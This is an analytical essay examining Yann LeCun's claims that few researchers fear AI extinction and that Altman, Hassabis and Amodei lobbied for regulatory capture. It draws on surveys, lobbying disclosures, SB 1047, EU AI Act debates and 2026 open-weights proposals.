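The public record also contradicts "few exceptions", if the phrase means a handful of people. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and several hundred other researchers, engineers and executives signed it.

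In October 2023, days before LeCun's reply to Tegmark, 24 authors published a paper on managing AI risks, which warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. The authors included all three scientists whom LeCun called exceptions, as well as Andrew Yao, who like LeCun has won the Turing Award, and the Berkeley computer scientists Dawn Song and Pieter Abbeel. Some authors were not AI researchers, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

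By 2026, much longer lists of signatories were coming from inside the industry. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies had called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier AI if the risks outpaced human oversight. This call is weaker evidence that researchers fear extinction than the 2023 statement, because someone could sign it out of concern about cyberattacks alone.

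Several hundred signers are more than a few, whatever the size of the field, but these lists, like Mozilla's letter on openness, cannot show what share of researchers agrees. The signers' eminence doesn't help us estimate that share, because the most famous researchers, including Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, may not think like the rest of the field.

### How well do researchers know their colleagues' opinions?

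LeCun's estimate of what most researchers think was an impression formed over a long career in the field. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues tested how accurate such impressions are among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their NLP Community Metasurvey asked respondents for their own views on disputed questions and for predictions of how others would answer.

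Grace and colleagues report that 36 per cent of respondents agreed, and 64 per cent disagreed, that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That would support LeCun's claim of a majority, but 36 per cent is more than a few exceptions. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, so this survey could also have missed a silent group.

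The predictions were often wrong. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that making models bigger would solve practical problems, and underestimated how many thought that linguistic structure mattered. This lends some support to the idea behind LeCun's call, because the enthusiasts for scale, whose numbers were overestimated, were prominent at the time. People who heard a lot about extinction in 2023 could likewise have overestimated how many researchers feared it. But LeCun was also guessing at his colleagues' opinions, and the NLP researchers misjudged their colleagues despite long experience in the field.

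## Were Altman, Hassabis and Amodei lobbying for regulatory capture?

All three men's companies lobbied, but in 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic spent far less on it than Meta, LeCun's employer. Some of the rules the three men favoured would have made it harder to release powerful open models, which supports part of LeCun's complaint. But when legislators in Brussels and California drafted rules, OpenAI and Google mostly pushed for weaker ones. There is little evidence that any of the three invented the dangers to get the rules he wanted, and LeCun's own accusations have often not gone that far.

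### How much they lobbied

American law requires companies to disclose what they spend lobbying the federal government. The website PowerMap (2026) gives totals for 2023, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives them for the second quarter of 2026.

| Company | All of 2023 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.2 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $11.4 million | $3.57 million |
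| Anthropic | $280,000 | nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.2 million |

In the year that LeCun accused the three executives of "massive corporate lobbying", Meta spent about 35 times as much on lobbying as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. PowerMap may have misdated some of its other figures, because its 2024 totals for Amazon, Google and Microsoft match the 2025 totals in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. But no plausible error would account for so large a difference. A fairer objection is that Meta and Google lobby on many issues besides AI. In the spring of 2026, for example, Meta's lobbyists also worked on child safety, privacy and energy.

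Disclosed spending also leaves out the free access that famous chief executives get. NBC Chicago reported that DeepMind was closely informing the British government's approach to AI before the November 2023 summit, which would not appear in an American filing. LeCun may have meant this sort of influence. He had it too, having testified to a Senate committee that September.

The newer companies have since become serious lobbyists. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, more than any other big technology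 company.

Election spending is now much larger than any of these sums. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. The total includes money from Altman and Anthropic, but also from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has promised since 2023 to back candidates who oppose what it considers misguided regulation. Meta separately set aside $65 million for state elections. The three companies did lobby, as LeCun said, but he was wrong to suggest that most of the lobbying was on their side.

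### What would count as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and came about through industry influence. Under this definition, no amount of lobbying is capture by itself, and a testing law that happened to help OpenAI would not count if it left the public better off. LeCun, like most people in the AI debate, uses the term more narrowly, to mean established firms supporting strict rules to keep competitors out.

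In January and February 2024 Wei conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, most of them in the United States. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. He showed them a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Wei and colleagues report six that came up often:

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
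|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | lobby, hold private meetings and dinners, testify | 13 |
| Academic capture | fund researchers, or promote those who already agree | 10 |
| Information management | choose what officials find out about their systems | 9 |
| Status | benefit from officials' deference to experts and famous executives | 7 |
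| Media capture | sponsor articles and events, befriend journalists | 7 |

Opponents of regulation use these channels too. As an example of agenda-setting, the interviewees mentioned companies that argue against regulating open-source models on the grounds that the models drive economic growth. As an example of influence through status, they described executives who dismiss outside experts as out of date and promote "builders", who supposedly understand AI too well to fear it. LeCun made a similar appeal to technical authority when he called on scientists and engineers to speak up, though in his case the expertise was real.

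Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The majority worried that industry influence would produce rules that were too weak, or no rules at all, which is the opposite of what LeCun feared. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One pointed out that legal barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

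That last argument applies better to companies training a model from scratch than to the many users and developers who build on someone else's released model. A rule that stopped Meta from releasing Llama's successors would have affected all of those users and developers. The sample was also small and partly a convenience sample, and in early 2024 the experts were discussing American rules that barely existed. Wei and colleagues cited LeCun among those whose accusations of capture seemed to serve their own interests.

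### What the companies asked for

LeCun's best evidence in 2023 was what the three men had said about licences and open release. In May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license AI development above a certain level of capability. In July, Amodei told senators that a company can monitor use of a model it controls and cut off anyone who misuses it, but loses that control once it releases the model openly. According to 观察者网, he warned that this could lead somewhere very dangerous. Hassabis told CNBC that misuse raised a question about "access to these systems".

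None of these statements called for a general ban on open models. Later in May, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that open-source projects below a high threshold of capability should need no licence. This would have exempted students and most start-ups, but not a company that wanted to give away a model as powerful as OpenAI's own. In 2023 the most prominent Western company with that ambition was Meta, so LeCun had reason to think such rules would hurt his side, whatever Altman intended.

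LeCun accepted rules for products but not for research, and in a post collected on Hugging Face he opposed any that "would make open source AI illegal or difficult". This distinction doesn't settle the disputed case of releasing a model's weights, which both publishes research and supplies something people can use the same day.

In Europe, the companies mostly wanted less regulation. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied officials to soften the EU's AI Act, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk. Companies that favoured open models also lobbied. Two of Wei's interviewees brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral, a start-up known for its open-weight models. He then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from requirements in the Act. Another interviewee described attempts to weaken the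 law by stretching its open-source exemption. When the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it and Meta refused.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was a more direct test. It would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and held them liable if they did not. LeCun and other critics argued that nobody could take responsibility for what strangers did with an open model. The bill was a good opportunity for OpenAI if it wanted strict rules to hold back open rivals, but OpenAI opposed it, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor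 vetoed it.

This record is strong evidence against the charge against OpenAI and Google. A company might support licensing in a speech because it sounds responsible, then fight any bill that would bind it. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation more warmly in public than in private. Such behaviour would be a good reason to distrust a company, but it is not the kind of capture LeCun described. The charge fits Anthropic better, since it was more willing to accept binding rules, although it also asked for weaker ones.

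### The 2026 proposals

By the summer of 2026 all three executives had published plans for regulating the most capable models. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares them:

- **Amodei** wants a federal agency, modelled on the one that oversees American aviation, with the power to block a model's release from the start.
- **Hassabis** wants a standards body that the industry pays for and the government supervises. Its reviews would begin as voluntary and could later become a condition of selling a model.
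- **Altman** wants an international forum led by the United States to certify companies and countries, with access to models and markets as the reward for complying.

These proposals are much closer to what LeCun warned about than anything the companies supported in 2023 and 2024. Large companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get a model certified, and Axios notes that start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. An industry-funded body also raises the question of who would run it. But all three plans target a small class of very powerful models, so the companies' own products would be among the first that regulators examined.

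Regulators had already shown that they could hurt the leading AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes how export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks that summer after a dispute over a security flaw. A company that wants regulation only to protect its market share risks similar treatment. It might still take that risk if it expected to survive delays that would ruin a smaller rival.

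David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's AI adviser, repeated the accusation of regulatory capture in August. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports his view that Anthropic uses fear to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Amodei replied that the company tries to design proposals that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the rules it had backed exempted companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or applied only to the most advanced models.

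Those exemptions answer the objection well for small companies, but they do less for openness, because a large company that releases its weights gets no exemption for doing so. Kahn compares AI developers to restaurants, thousands of which thrive in San Francisco despite food safety inspections. The comparison shows that regulation need not destroy competition. But while a small restaurant can pass the same inspection as a chain, the developer of an open model may be unable to meet a requirement to monitor users, however much it spends.

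Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic and a co-founder of the software company Palantir, also warned in September 2026 that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI favoured could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. His warning is more credible because he stood to gain from Anthropic's success, although he also invests in start-ups that such rules might harm.

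### The quarrel over open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed almost as well as the best American ones, and reports spread that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. An open letter dated 24 July urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories and credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while Axios credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The letter argued, much as LeCun had for years, that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and weakens competition, and that openness lets many more people find flaws and build safeguards.

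Google signed the letter, and OpenAI signed a little later. Both still made their money from closed models, so their signatures are some evidence against the view that they wanted to outlaw open ones. But signing a letter is easy and does not commit a company to opposing tests that open models might fail. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape a petition calling for tools to slow AI development.

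Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign. Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published three days after the date of the letter, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A ban on American businesses using Chinese models, he wrote, would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping the criminals and hostile governments who worried him. He asked instead for three measures:

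1. **Chip controls.** The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling.
2. **Limits on distillation.** Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Amodei wanted the government to act against companies that do this on an industrial scale to copy American models.
3. **Mandatory safety testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models would be exempt.

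The first two measures would mainly affect Chinese laboratories, which make most of the leading open-weight models. The measures would therefore reduce the competition Anthropic faces from open models, even if their only purpose is national security. Amodei is right that they apply whether or not a company releases its weights, but they would still reduce that competition.

The third measure formally treats open and closed models alike, but open ones might fail more often because their developers cannot recall them or control how people use them. Amodei acknowledged both problems and said that testing should determine how much extra risk open models carry and whether developers can reduce it. He also disputed the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence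 took years.

Whether mandatory testing would amount to capture therefore depends on how dangerous the models are, which can't be determined from the lobbying record. If a powerful open model could help someone start a pandemic, a test that kept it off the internet would serve the public, and Anthropic's profit from it would be incidental. If the danger is as exaggerated as LeCun thinks, the same test would deprive people of a useful technology and send customers to companies that sell closed models.

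### Did they believe what they said?

Hassabis told CNBC on 31 October 2023 that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture and that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He was worried about misuse, near-term harms such as deepfakes, and whether people could control much more capable systems. He wanted to discuss the question of control well before it became urgent. His denial is weak evidence by itself, because someone seeking regulatory capture would also deny it.

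Andrew Ng had accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). His departure is good evidence that he was sincere, but it is not evidence that executives who kept their jobs were. It also does not rebut LeCun, who thought Hinton was helping the companies without meaning to.

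Mark Chen of OpenAI has said that people worried about AI safety years before there was a market to protect, and his point applies to the companies themselves. LeCun's own attack on Amodei in November 2026 supports this. He traced Amodei's "spiel" about the dangers back to GPT-2 and said its purpose was for Amodei to "stay in control" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). Amodei was a vice-president at OpenAI when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, more than a year before the company sold access to any model. If he has been giving the same warning ever since, he did not make it up to protect Anthropic's sales.

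The warning about GPT-2 was probably overdone, but that doesn't make it dishonest. 观察者网 cites tests in which Cornell researchers scored the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full version scored 6.91, hardly more than the 6.72 for a version half the size that OpenAI had already released.

LeCun has gone back and forth on whether these leaders were honest. In autumn 2023 he wrote that at least one big technology company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk", which implied that others were. He then added that "lying" was a big word he had not used, and that some of the leaders were genuinely worried, as VentureBeat reported. He thought they exaggerated the risk and had a superiority complex, which led them to think they could be trusted with powerful AI but the public could not.

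LeCun was still undecided three years later. In October 2026 he told Forlini that Amodei was "deluded", which would mean that Amodei believes what he says. Seven weeks later he accused Amodei of wanting control. Both could be true, since someone can honestly overestimate both a danger and his own fitness to manage it. But the Senate testimony that LeCun reposted shows Amodei warning about open release and gives no indication of a hidden motive.

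### LeCun's own interests

In 2023 LeCun worked for Meta, which benefited from open models because outside developers improved its software for free and cheap models put pressure on rivals that sold theirs. Researchers' low trust in Facebook in 2019 suggests that many would have wanted to examine Meta's motives as closely as OpenAI's. In December 2023 The Star carried an Associated Press report that technology leaders were lobbying to shape the new rules in their favour, but did not all want the same rules.

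Meta's interest cannot explain everything LeCun has said, however, because he has kept making the same arguments since he left the company. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes his speech at the UN's Open Source Week in 2026. In the speech, he repeated his 2023 warning about a few American and Chinese companies controlling AI, and said that people would soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He compared restricting access to AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century.

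He also described a plan for institutions around the world to train a shared open model without handing over their data. He said he had tried to get Meta's leadership to play an important role in it, but the idea "didn't quite fly". After leaving Meta, he started the effort, Project Tapestry, with colleagues at the non-profit AI Alliance. So on this point he wanted more openness than Meta did.

AMI Labs gives LeCun new interests. In the same speech he said that his company was betting on a different kind of AI that can deal with the physical world, and that today's language models were not very smart. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he predicted a "big bubble explosion" for AI laboratories unless they raised their prices, while he was raising $1 billion for his own venture. A founder in that position gains if investors doubt OpenAI and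 Anthropic, and if new companies can enter the market without a regulator's approval.
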